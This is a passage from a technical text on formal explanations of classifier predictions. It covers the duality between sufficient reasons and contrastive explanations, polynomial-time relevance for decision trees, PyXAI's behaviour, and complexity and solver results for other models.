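Testing for relevance requires considering combinations of features, and $m$ features form $2^m$ combinations, usually far too many to try. For a decision tree, a quick method is to list the prediction's contrastive explanations, which are the minimal sets of features one can change together to get a different prediction. A feature is relevant exactly when at least one of these sets contains it.

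### Each kind of explanation determines the other

A set of features hits a collection of sets if it has at least one feature in common with each of them. It is a minimal hitting set if it stops hitting them all as soon as it loses any one of its features. Write $\mathbb{A}$ for the set of all sufficient reasons for a prediction and $\mathbb{C}$ for the set of all its contrastive explanations. Then

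$$\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A}\iff\mathcal{X}\text{ is a minimal hitting set of }\mathbb{C},$$

$$\mathcal{Y}\in\mathbb{C}\iff\mathcal{Y}\text{ is a minimal hitting set of }\mathbb{A}.$$

In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) credits this duality to 2020 work with Ignatiev and others, which built on Reiter's theory of diagnosing faults in a system.

In the orchid tree, the plant $(1,1,1,1)$ has the contrastive explanations $\{4\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. A set that hits all three must contain 4, along with either 1 or both 2 and 3. The minimal hitting sets are therefore $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$, which are the plant's two sufficient reasons. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons are the contrastive explanations. Feature 4 hits both reasons by itself, and a hitting set without 4 needs 1 for the first reason and either 2 or 3 for the second.

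A set $\mathcal{X}$ of features is sufficient if no change to the features outside it can alter the prediction. Any set of features whose change can alter the prediction contains a contrastive explanation, because one can drop superfluous features until none are left. So $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient exactly when no contrastive explanation lies wholly outside it, that is, when $\mathcal{X}$ hits every contrastive explanation. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. Conversely, changing the features in $\mathcal{Y}$ can alter the prediction exactly when the features outside $\mathcal{Y}$ are not sufficient, which means that no sufficient reason lies wholly outside $\mathcal{Y}$ and so $\mathcal{Y}$ hits every sufficient reason. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of this kind, so they are the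 minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

The duality gives one test for relevance and another for necessity. The necessity test confirms the single-change theorem. A feature $t$ is in every sufficient reason exactly when $\{t\}$ hits them all, which makes $\{t\}$ a contrastive explanation.

For relevance, the claim is that

$$t\text{ is relevant}\iff t\in\mathcal{Y}\text{ for some }\mathcal{Y}\in\mathbb{C}.$$

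Suppose a contrastive explanation $\mathcal{Y}$ contains $t$. If we fix $t$ and all the features outside $\mathcal{Y}$, only $\mathcal{Y}\setminus\{t\}$ remains free. Since $\mathcal{Y}$ is minimal, changing those free features cannot alter the prediction, so the fixed features are sufficient and contain some sufficient reason. That reason must share a feature with $\mathcal{Y}$, and $t$ is the only fixed feature in $\mathcal{Y}$, so the reason contains $t$. Conversely, suppose a sufficient reason $\mathcal{X}$ contains $t$. Since $\mathcal{X}$ is minimal, $\mathcal{X}\setminus\{t\}$ is not sufficient, so changing $t$ together with the features outside $\mathcal{X}$ can alter the prediction. Some contrastive explanation lies among those features, and it must share a feature with $\mathcal{X}$, which can only be $t$.

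A single list of contrastive explanations is therefore enough to find both the relevant and the necessary features. The relevant features are all those that appear in the list, and the necessary features are those that each form an explanation by themselves.

### Witnesses

To prove that one particular feature is relevant, a single set is enough. Huang and colleagues call a set $\mathcal{W}$ containing $t$ a witness for the relevance of $t$ if

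$$\mathcal{W}\text{ is sufficient}\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal{W}\setminus\{t\}\text{ is not sufficient}.$$

If $t$ is relevant, any sufficient reason that contains it is a witness. Conversely, suppose $\mathcal{W}$ is a witness. Because $\mathcal{W}$ is sufficient, it contains at least one sufficient reason. If a sufficient reason $\mathcal{Z}\subseteq\mathcal{W}$ did not contain $t$, it would lie inside $\mathcal{W}\setminus\{t\}$, which would then be sufficient too, contrary to the definition of a witness. So every sufficient reason inside $\mathcal{W}$ contains $t$, and $t$ is relevant.

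A witness may contain superfluous features. For the plant $(1,1,1,1)$, the set $\{1,2,4\}$ is sufficient, but $\{2,4\}$ is not, since the tree rejects the plant $(0,1,0,1)$. So $\{1,2,4\}$ is a witness for feature 1, even though feature 2 is superfluous. Verifying a witness takes two sufficiency checks, whatever its size, while the number of checks needed to verify a sufficient reason grows with its size. Running the deletion procedure on a witness for $t$ gives a sufficient reason that contains $t$, whatever the order of deletion.

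A feature is necessary exactly when the set of all features is a witness for it, so a test for necessity only has to check one set. A test for relevance may have to check all $2^{m-1}$ sets that contain the feature, because the failure of one set doesn't rule out the others. For example, the set of all four features is not a witness for feature 1 at $(1,1,1,1)$, but $\{1,2,4\}$ is. This search makes relevance hard to decide for many models other than decision trees.

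The witness form also explains what relevance means. Let $\mathcal{S}=\mathcal{W}\setminus\{t\}$. Knowing only that an input shares the instance's values on $\mathcal{S}$ does not determine its class, but also knowing that it has the instance's value for $t$ does. For feature 2 at $(1,1,1,1)$, take $\mathcal{S}=\{3,4\}$. A sympodial plant with large flowers may or may not be a Cattleya, but if it also has one or two leaves, it must be one. There are therefore two plants that differ only in feature 2 and are classified differently. The tree rejects $(0,0,1,1)$ and accepts $(0,1,1,1)$, and both plants share the instance's values for features 3 and 4 but not its fragrance.

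A concrete case of this kind is not enough to prove relevance, because the shared values together with $t$ must settle the class for every input that has them. Consider the classifier

$$g=(x_2\wedge x_3)\vee(x_1\wedge\bar{x}_2\wedge\bar{x}_3)$$

at the instance $(1,1,1)$, where $\bar{x}_2$ means that $x_2$ is 0. The only sufficient reason is $\{2,3\}$, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 turns the output at $(0,0,0)$ from 0 into 1. Having $x_1=1$ settles nothing in general, since $(1,1,0)$ still gets output 0.

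### The algorithm for decision trees

Audemard and colleagues use literals and clauses to compute the relevant and necessary features of a tree's prediction. A literal is a statement that a feature has the value 1 ($x_i$) or 0 ($\bar{x}_i$), and a clause is several literals joined by "or".

1. For each path from the root to a leaf with the opposite label, write the clause which states that an input departs from that path somewhere.
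2. In each clause, keep only the literals that are true of the instance.
3. Delete every clause that contains another clause.
4. Take the union of the remaining clauses to get the relevant features. The clauses with a single literal give the necessary features.

The orchid tree tests the features in the order $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4$ and has seven leaves labelled "other orchid". For the plant $(1,1,1,1)$, the true literals are the ones without a bar.

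| Path to "other orchid" | Clause | Features kept | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0,\ x_2=0$ | $x_1\vee x_2$ | {1,2} | remains |
| $x_1=0,\ x_2=1,\ x_3=0$ | $x_1\vee\bar{x}_2\vee x_3$ | {1,3} | remains |
| $x_1=0,\ x_2=1,\ x_3=1,\ x_4=0$ | $x_1\vee\bar{x}_2\vee\bar{x}_3\vee x_4$ | {1,4} | deleted, contains {4} |
| $x_1=1,\ x_2=0,\ x_3=0,\ x_4=0$ | $\bar{x}_1\vee x_2\vee x_3\vee x_4$ | {2,3,4} | deleted, contains {4} |
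| $x_1=1,\ x_2=0,\ x_3=1,\ x_4=0$ | $\bar{x}_1\vee x_2\vee\bar{x}_3\vee x_4$ | {2,4} | deleted, contains {4} |
| $x_1=1,\ x_2=1,\ x_3=0,\ x_4=0$ | $\bar{x}_1\vee\bar{x}_2\vee x_3\vee x_4$ | {3,4} | deleted, contains {4} |
| $x_1=1,\ x_2=1,\ x_3=1,\ x_4=0$ | $\bar{x}_1\vee\bar{x}_2\vee\bar{x}_3\vee x_4$ | {4} | remains |

The remaining sets are $\{4\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, exactly the contrastive explanations. All four features are relevant, and feature 4 is necessary.

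The method works because the features kept in step 2 are the ones on which the path conflicts with the instance. Changing them sends the instance down that path to the other label, so each kept set is enough to alter the prediction. The method also finds every contrastive explanation. For any contrastive explanation $\mathcal{Y}$, some input differs from the instance only on $\mathcal{Y}$ and gets the other label. The path that input follows can conflict with the instance only on features in $\mathcal{Y}$. Changing the conflicting features is enough to alter the prediction, so by minimality they must be all of $\mathcal{Y}$. After step 3, only the minimal sets are left.

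Without step 3, the method would count too many features as relevant. For the plant $(0,1,1,1)$, which lacks fragrance, the seven paths give $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{4\}$, $\{1,2,3,4\}$, $\{1,2,4\}$, $\{1,3,4\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. Feature 1 occurs in four of these sets, but each of those also contains $\{4\}$. Making the plant non-sympodial is enough for the tree to reject it, so making it fragrant as well is unnecessary. Step 3 deletes the four sets and leaves $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{4\}$, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

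For a rejected plant, the algorithm instead uses the paths to "Cattleya". At $(0,0,0,0)$, these five paths reduce to the sets $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$. All four features are relevant because each occurs in at least one of these sets, and none is necessary because both sets contain more than one feature.

### Few contrastive explanations, many sufficient reasons

Every contrastive explanation for a tree's prediction comes from a path to a leaf with the opposite label, so the number of such leaves is an upper limit on the number of contrastive explanations. The number of sufficient reasons can exceed this limit because each one must include a feature from every contrastive explanation, and the number of ways to choose those features can double with each additional explanation.

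A family of trees that Audemard and colleagues use in a proof shows how far the two numbers can diverge. The root tests a feature $a_1$. If $a_1=0$, the tree tests $b_1$ and outputs its value. If $a_1=1$, it moves on to $a_2$, with $b_2$ playing the same part, and so on down to a last feature $a_k$, whose value it outputs. Take the instance in which every feature is 1, so that the output is 1. To reach a leaf labelled 0, one must change either $a_k$ alone or some pair $a_i$ and $b_i$. That makes $k$ contrastive explanations:

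$$\{a_1,b_1\},\ \{a_2,b_2\},\ \dots,\ \{a_{k-1},b_{k-1}\},\ \{a_k\}.$$

Each sufficient reason consists of $a_k$ and one feature from each pair, so there are $2^{k-1}$ of them. With $k=41$, the tree has 81 features and 81 tests. The prediction has 41 contrastive explanations and more than a trillion sufficient reasons. Reading the 41 contrastive explanations is enough to show that all 81 features are relevant and that only $a_{41}$ is necessary.

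Trees learned from data behave similarly. Audemard and colleagues trained ten trees with no depth limit on each of 90 datasets and explained up to 100 predictions per tree. The table gives results for five of the datasets. The features are the yes/no conditions that the trees use. Their number is averaged over the ten trees, and the other figures are medians over the predictions.

| Dataset | Features | Necessary | Relevant | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
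|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 46 | 3 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| recidivism | 148 | 6 | 60 | 54 | 10,387 |
| spambase | 265 | 9 | 68 | 50 | 15,712 |
| MNIST, digits 4 and 9 | 268 | 9 | 91 | 61 | 7,392,384 |
| lending loan | 1,131 | 8 | 226 | 157 | 459,258,918,095,775 |

From the first row to the last, the median number of contrastive explanations grows about twelvefold, while the number of sufficient reasons grows by a factor of nearly 30 trillion. The contrastive explanations are also short, with a median of two or three conditions in these datasets. The set of relevant features is harder to use because, although it leaves out most of the conditions in the tree, few people would read through the remaining 226 to understand one loan decision. Capdevielle and Cifuentes also warn that relevance may be too weak to rank features by, because so many features can be relevant.

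### Running time and more general trees

Audemard and colleagues gave the running time of their algorithm as $O((n+|T|)\times|T|)$ for a tree with $n$ features and $|T|$ nodes. Capdevielle and Cifuentes corrected this in 2025 to

$$O(|X|\,|T|^2),$$

where $|X|$ is the number of features. The original proof treats the clauses as having no greater total length than the tree. But a path can test every feature, and paths that share their upper tests each repeat them in their own clause. There can be about $|T|$ clauses with up to $|X|$ literals each, so comparing every pair takes up to $|X||T|^2$ steps. For a tree with 100 features and 1,000 nodes, the old formula gives about a million steps and the new one 100 million, ignoring constant factors. Both are polynomial, so the conclusion that relevance is easy to decide for trees stands.

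Capdevielle and Cifuentes also describe a test for a single feature $t$ that finds a witness directly. The test is to find, among the sets left after step 2, a set $B$ that contains $t$ and for which no set in the list fits inside $B\setminus\{t\}$. The features outside $B$, together with $t$, then hit every set in the list and are therefore sufficient, but without $t$ they miss $B$ and are not sufficient. For feature 1 at $(1,1,1,1)$, $B=\{1,4\}$ fails because $\{4\}$, which is also in the list, fits inside $B\setminus\{1\}$. $B=\{1,2\}$ succeeds and gives the witness $\{1,3,4\}$. In the worst case, the test takes as long as finding all the relevant features at once.

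The same idea can test whether several features ever occur together in one sufficient reason. For example, features 1 and 2 are both relevant at $(1,1,1,1)$, but no sufficient reason contains both. Each feature in the group must now have its own set that no other chosen feature hits, and the algorithm tries all combinations of such sets. This takes time $O(|X||T|^{|Y|+1})$ for a group $Y$ of features, which is polynomial for pairs or triples. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that the problem is NP-complete for groups of arbitrary size, even though deciding relevance for each feature separately is easy.

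The algorithm also works on trees with more than two classes if one first relabels every leaf with the predicted class as 1 and every other leaf as 0. This doesn't change the sufficient reasons, because they depend only on whether an input gets the predicted class.

A path may test the same numerical feature against several thresholds. Capdevielle and Cifuentes put a feature in a path's set if the instance fails at least one of the path's tests on it. The instance can then be sent down the path by giving each feature in the set a value that passes all the path's tests on it. Such values don't exist for a path that no input can follow, such as one that requires an age both under 20 and over 30, so these paths are discarded first. The running time stays at $O(|X||T|^2)$. In their film recommender, the sufficient reasons are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}, and the contrastive explanations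 are {duration} and {rating, year}. Changing the rating can therefore contribute to a rejection, but only if the year changes too.

The algorithm doesn't need a tree as such, only a list of clauses that together describe when the classifier gives the predicted class. Darwiche and Ji discuss a classifier that admits an applicant if

$$(E\vee G)\wedge(E\vee R)\wedge(E\vee W)\wedge(F\vee R)\wedge(\bar{F}\vee G\vee W)$$

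is true, where $E$ stands for passing the entrance exam, $F$ for applying for the first time, $G$ for good grades, $W$ for work experience and $R$ for a rich hometown. An applicant named Luna has all of these except $F$, since she has applied before. Keeping the literals that are true of her gives $\{E,G\}$, $\{E,R\}$, $\{E,W\}$, $\{R\}$ and $\{F,G,W\}$, and $\{E,R\}$ drops out because it contains $\{R\}$. All five features are relevant to her admission, and her hometown is necessary. Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased, because the classifier would have turned her down if she had come from a poorer town. A decision tree supplies a short list of clauses for every class. Other models may have a short list for one class and only an enormous one for another.

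### Computing both sets with PyXAI

*PyXAI* (2024) describes a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. For a decision tree, the function `necessary_literals()` returns the necessary features. According to PyXAI's *Class ExplainerDT (extends Explainer)*, `relevant_literals()` collects only the literals in clauses with more than one literal, so it leaves out the necessary features, even though they are also relevant. For the plant $(1,1,1,1)$, it returns features 1, 2 and 3 but not feature 4. A user has to combine the two lists to get all the relevant features. `relevant_literals()` also omits any features that the user has excluded from explanations, while `necessary_literals()` may include them.

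In an example in PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, the library finds 15 sufficient reasons for one prediction by a 574-node tree trained on the compas data about criminal defendants. It lists one condition, on a feature named "score_factor", as necessary and 14 others as relevant. The relevant list omits the necessary condition, although that condition occurs in every sufficient reason. The library's count of how many sufficient reasons contain each condition includes all 15 conditions. The same page includes code that builds the orchid tree and checks the sufficient reasons for $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(0,0,0,0)$. Version 2.0.0 renamed the module `Explainer` to `Explaining`, according to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, so code written for older versions needs that change before it will run.

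With numerical features, PyXAI may also count more features as relevant than the definition used here, because it works with the conditions in the tree, such as "age over 5", instead of fixing the feature at the instance's exact value. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported that many PyXAI explanations were incorrect. PyXAI's developers fixed one bug, in how random forests break ties, and in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"* they attributed most of the remaining discrepancies to this difference in definitions.

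Their example is a model that approves a medication for patients over 5 who are no older than 30 or unvaccinated. The patient is 25 and unvaccinated. A tree for this rule has two paths to refusal, one for patients aged 5 or under and one for vaccinated patients over 30. When the sets contain conditions, step 2 keeps one set with "over 5" and another with "30 or under" and "unvaccinated". Neither set contains the other, so vaccination is relevant. When the sets contain features, step 2 keeps $\{\text{age}\}$ and $\{\text{age},\text{vaccination}\}$. Step 3 deletes the second because it contains the first, so vaccination is irrelevant.

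Both answers are correct for the question they address. An age of exactly 25 guarantees approval, so vaccination adds nothing. Knowing only that the patient is over 5 doesn't guarantee approval, so vaccination can matter. The developers prefer conditions because the explanations cover more patients and show in which direction a value would have to change. Translating PyXAI's relevant conditions back into features never loses a relevant feature, because every contrastive set of features comes from a path that also yields a contrastive set of conditions on the same features. It can add irrelevant features, such as vaccination here, so a user who wants the feature-level answer should convert each path's set of conditions to features before deleting any set that contains another.

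## Deciding relevance in models other than decision trees

A decision tree has one path per leaf, so its list of contrastive explanations is short and relevance is easy to decide. Most other models have no such short list, so finding out whether a feature belongs to some sufficient reason requires a search among sets of features. For many kinds of model, no search method can always be fast unless P = NP. Solvers can still decide relevance, often within seconds, for circuits with hundreds of features and for forests of 100 trees. They cannot yet give exact answers for neural networks of practical size.

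### NP and the level above it

The standard example of a hard search problem is satisfiability. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes it in plain language as a puzzle with $n$ switches and some conditions on their positions. Each condition involves up to three switches and might require, for instance, that the first be on or the second off. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Checking one setting is easy, but there are $2^n$ of them.

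Satisfiability is in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that one can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems need not be in NP themselves. Those that are, including satisfiability, are called NP-complete.

Relevance is in NP for any model whose sufficient sets are easy to check. A witness is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient without the target feature, so verifying one takes two sufficiency checks. For a random forest or a neural network, even one check is a hard search through the values of the free features. Deciding relevance then means determining whether there is a witness that keeps the prediction the same for all values of the other features. This is like determining whether a player has a first move that wins against every reply. Problems of this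 form make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Complexity theorists widely believe that the hardest problems in this class are harder than anything in NP, and that solving them would take more than a polynomial number of calls to even an instant satisfiability solver in the worst case.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that satisfiability takes time growing at least like $2^{\delta n}$ for some fixed $\delta>0$. OpenAI checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, finds that the statement checked in Lean is the intended one, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The new algorithm's running time eventually grows more slowly than $2^{\delta n}$ for every $\delta>0$, but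 it is not polynomial, so the hardness results for relevance stand. The algorithm also doesn't help in practice, because Szeider calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### How hard relevance is for each model

| Model | Checking one sufficient set | Deciding relevance |
|---|---|---|
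| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| Free or ordered binary decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete |
| d-DNNF circuit | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Linear classifier | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Naive Bayes classifier | polynomial | in NP (upper bound only) |
| DNF formula | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Random forest, boosted trees, neural network | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

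Huang and colleagues proved the results for free diagrams, d-DNNF circuits and monotonic classifiers. They also showed that relevance is in $\Sigma_2^P$ for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Bassan and colleagues asked whether a feature is redundant, their word for irrelevant. They list this problem as coNP-complete for free diagrams and linear classifiers, and as $\Pi_2^P$-complete for neural networks with yes/no inputs, where $\Pi_2^P$ is the class of complements of problems in $\Sigma_2^P$. Exchanging the "yes" and "no" answers turns these into the results for relevance in the table.

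They say in their summary that redundancy is harder to detect for one prediction than for a whole model "both for neural networks and decision trees". This is wrong for decision trees, where both questions can be answered in polynomial time. The proof concerns free diagrams, which generalise trees.

A diagram is harder than a tree because its branches can merge. If the paths split in two and rejoin $k$ times in a row, the diagram needs only a few nodes per split but has $2^k$ paths. The tree algorithm writes one clause per path, so it would take time exponential in $k$. A d-DNNF circuit is more general than a diagram. It combines conditions on single features using AND and OR gates. The inputs of an AND gate must share no features, and no two inputs of an OR gate can be true at once.

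According to Darwiche and Ji, people usually compile these diagrams and circuits from other classifiers, such as Bayesian networks, neural networks and random forests, rather than training them directly. Compiling is useful because many questions about the compiled version are easy to answer, but deciding relevance is not one of them.

For a DNF formula, the difficulty of deciding relevance depends on the prediction. Such a formula joins terms by "or", and each term is a conjunction of conditions, as in $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(x_3\wedge\bar{x}_4)$. If the formula rejects an instance, every term fails, which can be written directly as a short list of clauses. The tree algorithm works on that list unchanged, so deciding relevance takes polynomial time. The hard cases are therefore all accepted instances, where even checking one sufficient set means proving that what remains of the formula is true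 for all values of the free features.

A random forest can represent any DNF formula. For a formula with $k$ terms, the forest has one small tree per term and $k-1$ trees that always vote 1. A majority of these $2k-1$ trees votes 1 exactly when at least one term is true. Deciding relevance for forests is therefore at least as hard as for DNF formulas.

### Why linear classifiers are hard

Consider a linear classifier with positive whole-number weights that outputs 1 if the total weight of the features equal to 1 is at least a threshold $T$. At the instance where every feature is 1, a set is sufficient exactly when its weights add up to at least $T$. If the target feature has weight 1, it has a witness exactly when some of the other weights add up to $T-1$. Deciding whether such weights exist is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

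In the voting rule with weights 10, 5, 5, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 15, the last feature is relevant only if some of the other weights add up to 14. No combination does, so the feature is irrelevant. When all the weights are small whole numbers, as on a points-based scorecard, a computer can quickly list every possible total and decide whether a feature is relevant. The hard cases have large weights, which allow too many different totals to list.

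For linear classifiers, Bassan and colleagues list finding a smallest sufficient reason as a polynomial-time problem. One can add features in order of how strongly they support the prediction and stop once they guarantee it. For decision trees, by contrast, finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard but deciding relevance is easy, so a model that makes one problem easy need not make the other easy.

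### Satisfiability inside a monotonic classifier

The proof by Huang and colleagues for monotonic classifiers turns any satisfiability problem into a question about one feature's relevance. Start with a formula $\Phi$ made of clauses over the variables $1,\dots,k$. Give each variable $i$ two yes/no features, $x_i$ for "variable $i$ is true" and $x_{i+k}$ for "variable $i$ is false", and add one more feature, $x_0$. Let $\tilde\Phi$ be the formula $\Phi$ with each negated variable replaced by its "false" feature. The classifier is

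$$\kappa(\mathbf{x})=1\iff (x_i=x_{i+k}=1\text{ for some }i)\ \text{ or }\ \big(x_0=1\text{ and }\tilde\Phi(x_1,\dots,x_{2k})=1\big).$$

It contains no negations, so raising a feature from 0 to 1 can never lower the output. Every feature of the instance is 1, and its prediction is 1. The claim is that feature 0 is relevant exactly when $\Phi$ is satisfiable.

Since the classifier is monotonic, a set is sufficient if the output is still 1 when all the features outside it are 0. A sufficient set without feature 0 therefore has to contain both features of some variable. A witness for feature 0 cannot contain such a pair, because it would then be sufficient without feature 0. It has to make $\tilde\Phi$ true instead, using at most one feature per variable. Reading the chosen features as "true" and "false" gives an assignment that satisfies $\Phi$. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a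 witness consisting of feature 0 and the feature that matches each variable's value.

For example, let $\Phi$ be $(a\vee b)\wedge(\bar{a}\vee\bar{b})$, which is true when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and let $a'$ and $b'$ be the two "false" features. The prediction has four sufficient reasons: $\{a,a'\}$, $\{b,b'\}$, $\{0,a,b'\}$ and $\{0,b,a'\}$. The two that contain feature 0 correspond to the formula's two satisfying assignments. Adding the clauses $(\bar{a}\vee b)$ and $(a\vee\bar{b})$ makes the formula unsatisfiable. Only $\{a,a'\}$ and $\{b,b'\}$ then remain as sufficient reasons, so feature 0 becomes irrelevant.

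### Ordered decision diagrams

An ordered binary decision diagram tests its features in the same order on every path. Capdevielle and Cifuentes noted in July 2025 that relevance remained an open problem for these diagrams. The hardness proof for free diagrams does not cover them because it needs two different orders. The proof gives every occurrence of a literal in a satisfiability formula its own feature and puts the target feature $t$ at the root. One branch tests the features clause by clause to check that each clause has a chosen literal, and the other tests them variable by variable to look for contradictory choices.

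Neither paper contains the change that settles the ordered case, but it is short. Let the instance have $t=1$ and every other feature equal to 0, and let the classifier output 0 in only two situations:

- $t=1$, exactly two of the other features are 1, and they stand for contradictory literals such as $a$ and $\bar{a}$;
- $t=0$, and every clause has at least one feature equal to 1.

The instance gets output 1. Let $U$ be a set of freed features that excludes $t$. With $t$ fixed at 1, the output must stay 1 exactly when $U$ contains no contradictory pair. For such a $U$, freeing $t$ as well lets the output change exactly when $U$ contains a literal from every clause. A set $U$ that meets both conditions gives a satisfying assignment, so $t$ is relevant exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

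Both branches can now read the features clause by clause and still stay small. For $t=1$, the diagram only has to track which literal, if any, it has encountered so far, since three or more 1s always give output 1. For $t=0$, it tracks whether the current clause has a 1 yet. Relevance is therefore NP-complete for ordered diagrams too, which leaves decision trees, whose branches never merge, as the only exception.

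### Guess and check

The hardness results concern the worst case, and a good search can do far better on typical models. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues for monotonic classifiers lets a satisfiability solver propose candidate witnesses and learns from each failure. The solver works with a variable $s_i$ for each feature, where $s_i=1$ means that the candidate set contains feature $i$. For a target feature $t$, the algorithm repeats these steps:

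1. The solver finds a set $\mathcal{P}$ that contains $t$ and obeys all the clauses collected so far. If there is none, $t$ is irrelevant.
2. The algorithm checks whether $\mathcal{P}$ is sufficient. It runs the model twice, with all the free features at their lowest values and then at their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every input in between.
3. If $\mathcal{P}$ is not sufficient, no subset of it is either. The algorithm adds a clause requiring at least one of the features that $\mathcal{P}$ left out.
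4. If $\mathcal{P}$ is sufficient, the algorithm checks $\mathcal{P}\setminus\{t\}$ in the same way. If that set is not sufficient, $\mathcal{P}$ is a witness and $t$ is relevant.
5. If $\mathcal{P}\setminus\{t\}$ is also sufficient, $t$ adds nothing to $\mathcal{P}$ or to any larger set. The algorithm adds a clause requiring at least one feature of $\mathcal{P}\setminus\{t\}$ to be absent.

Take the two-out-of-three majority vote again, at the instance $(1,1,1,1)$, with the unused feature 4 as the target.

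| Candidate | Sufficient? | Sufficient without 4? | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | no | | $s_1\vee s_2\vee s_3$ |
| {1,4} | no | | $s_2\vee s_3$ |
| {1,2,4} | yes | yes | $\bar{s}_1\vee\bar{s}_2$ |
| {1,3,4} | yes | yes | $\bar{s}_1\vee\bar{s}_3$ |
| {2,3,4} | yes | yes | $\bar{s}_2\vee\bar{s}_3$ |
| {2,4} | no | | $s_1\vee s_3$ |
| {3,4} | no | | $s_1\vee s_2$ |

The clauses now require at least two of the first three features and allow at most one, so no candidate remains and feature 4 is irrelevant. The solver did not need to try $\{1,2,3,4\}$, because the third clause had already excluded it. The trace in the 2022 version of the paper has an error at the fifth candidate, where it adds the clause $s_1$ as if $\{2,3,4\}$ were not sufficient, and then stops. The conclusion is the same, but the correct run needs two more candidates.

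With feature 1 as the target, the search can end much sooner. The set $\{1\}$ is not sufficient. The search then finds that $\{1,2\}$ is sufficient and $\{2\}$ is not, so feature 1 is relevant. One such set is enough to prove relevance, but proving irrelevance requires clauses that exclude every set containing the target, which in the worst case can mean testing a huge number of candidates.

Shorter clauses exclude more sets. After $\{4\}$ fails, for instance, the algorithm could check that $\{1,4\}$ fails too and add $s_2\vee s_3$ immediately. The extra check requires running the model again, which was already the slowest part, so Huang and colleagues left it out.

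They tested the algorithm on deep lattice networks, a kind of neural network that guarantees monotonic predictions. They trained one network on each of five public datasets and, for each network, asked whether the feature was relevant in 200 randomly chosen pairs of an instance and a feature. Between 35% and 74% of the features were relevant, depending on the dataset. The average time per question ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 seconds, and the slowest question took 40 seconds. No question needed more than 291 candidates. Running the networks took at least 97% of the time, while the solver took a few hundredths of a second at most. A faster implementation of the networks would therefore speed up the whole test almost in proportion.

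### One formula for a whole circuit

In a d-DNNF circuit, one pass from the inputs to the output is enough to check whether a set of features is sufficient. When the prediction is 0, the pass treats every condition on a free feature as true and gives the other conditions their truth values for the instance. If the output is still 0, no values of the free features can change it to 1. This works because the inputs of an AND gate share no features, so if each can be true separately, they can all be true together.

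Huang and colleagues use this to write the search for a witness as a single satisfiability problem. The problem contains two copies of the circuit and, for each feature, a variable that records whether the set includes it. In one copy, only the features outside the set are free, and the output has to be 0. In the other, the target is free as well, and the output has to be 1. A solver either finds a witness or proves that there is none.

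The paper's example is a circuit that outputs 1 if $x_1\wedge x_2$, $x_1\wedge x_4$ or $x_3\wedge x_4$ is true. It outputs 0 for the instance $(0,1,0,0)$. With feature 3 as the target, the set $\{1,3\}$ passes both conditions, because fixing $x_1=0$ and $x_3=0$ makes all three conjunctions false, and freeing $x_3$ allows $x_3\wedge x_4$ to become true. Feature 2 has no witness because its value of 1 can only help the circuit output 1, so fixing it never helps to guarantee a 0.

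If the prediction is 1, the method needs a circuit for the opposite function. Such a circuit is easy to obtain for sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a type of d-DNNF circuit that branches on whole formulas instead of single features. Huang and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on SDDs. They used 11 circuits with 183 to 513 features and 3,704 to 9,472 nodes. They asked 100 questions about each circuit, all for instances with prediction 0.

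| Circuit | Features | Relevant | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 183 | 100% | 0.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Plants | 244 | 97% | 20.6 s | 950.7 s |
| Jester | 254 | 85% | 22.7 s | 362.1 s |
| Accidents | 415 | 97% | 3.5 s | 56.4 s |
| DNA | 513 | 91% | 11.0 s | 86.3 s |

Across all 11 circuits, 85% to 100% of the features were relevant, and the average time per question was at most 23 seconds on every circuit. The longest question, on the Plants circuit, took nearly 16 minutes. The number of features is a poor predictor of the time, since the largest circuit was faster on average than some with half as many features. These times are encouraging for an NP-complete problem, on a laptop and with 2022 software. But the circuits came from datasets for estimating probability distributions, and the instances were random. The experiment therefore shows how well the solver performs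 on circuits of this size, but it is much weaker evidence of how many features would be relevant to real decisions.

### Random forests

*Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended guess-and-check to any classifier that can be written as logical constraints. The loop stays the same, with one solver proposing candidate sets, but two model runs are no longer enough to check a candidate. Instead, a separate satisfiability solver searches for an input that matches the instance on the candidate set but gets a different class. If it proves that no such input exists, the set is sufficient.

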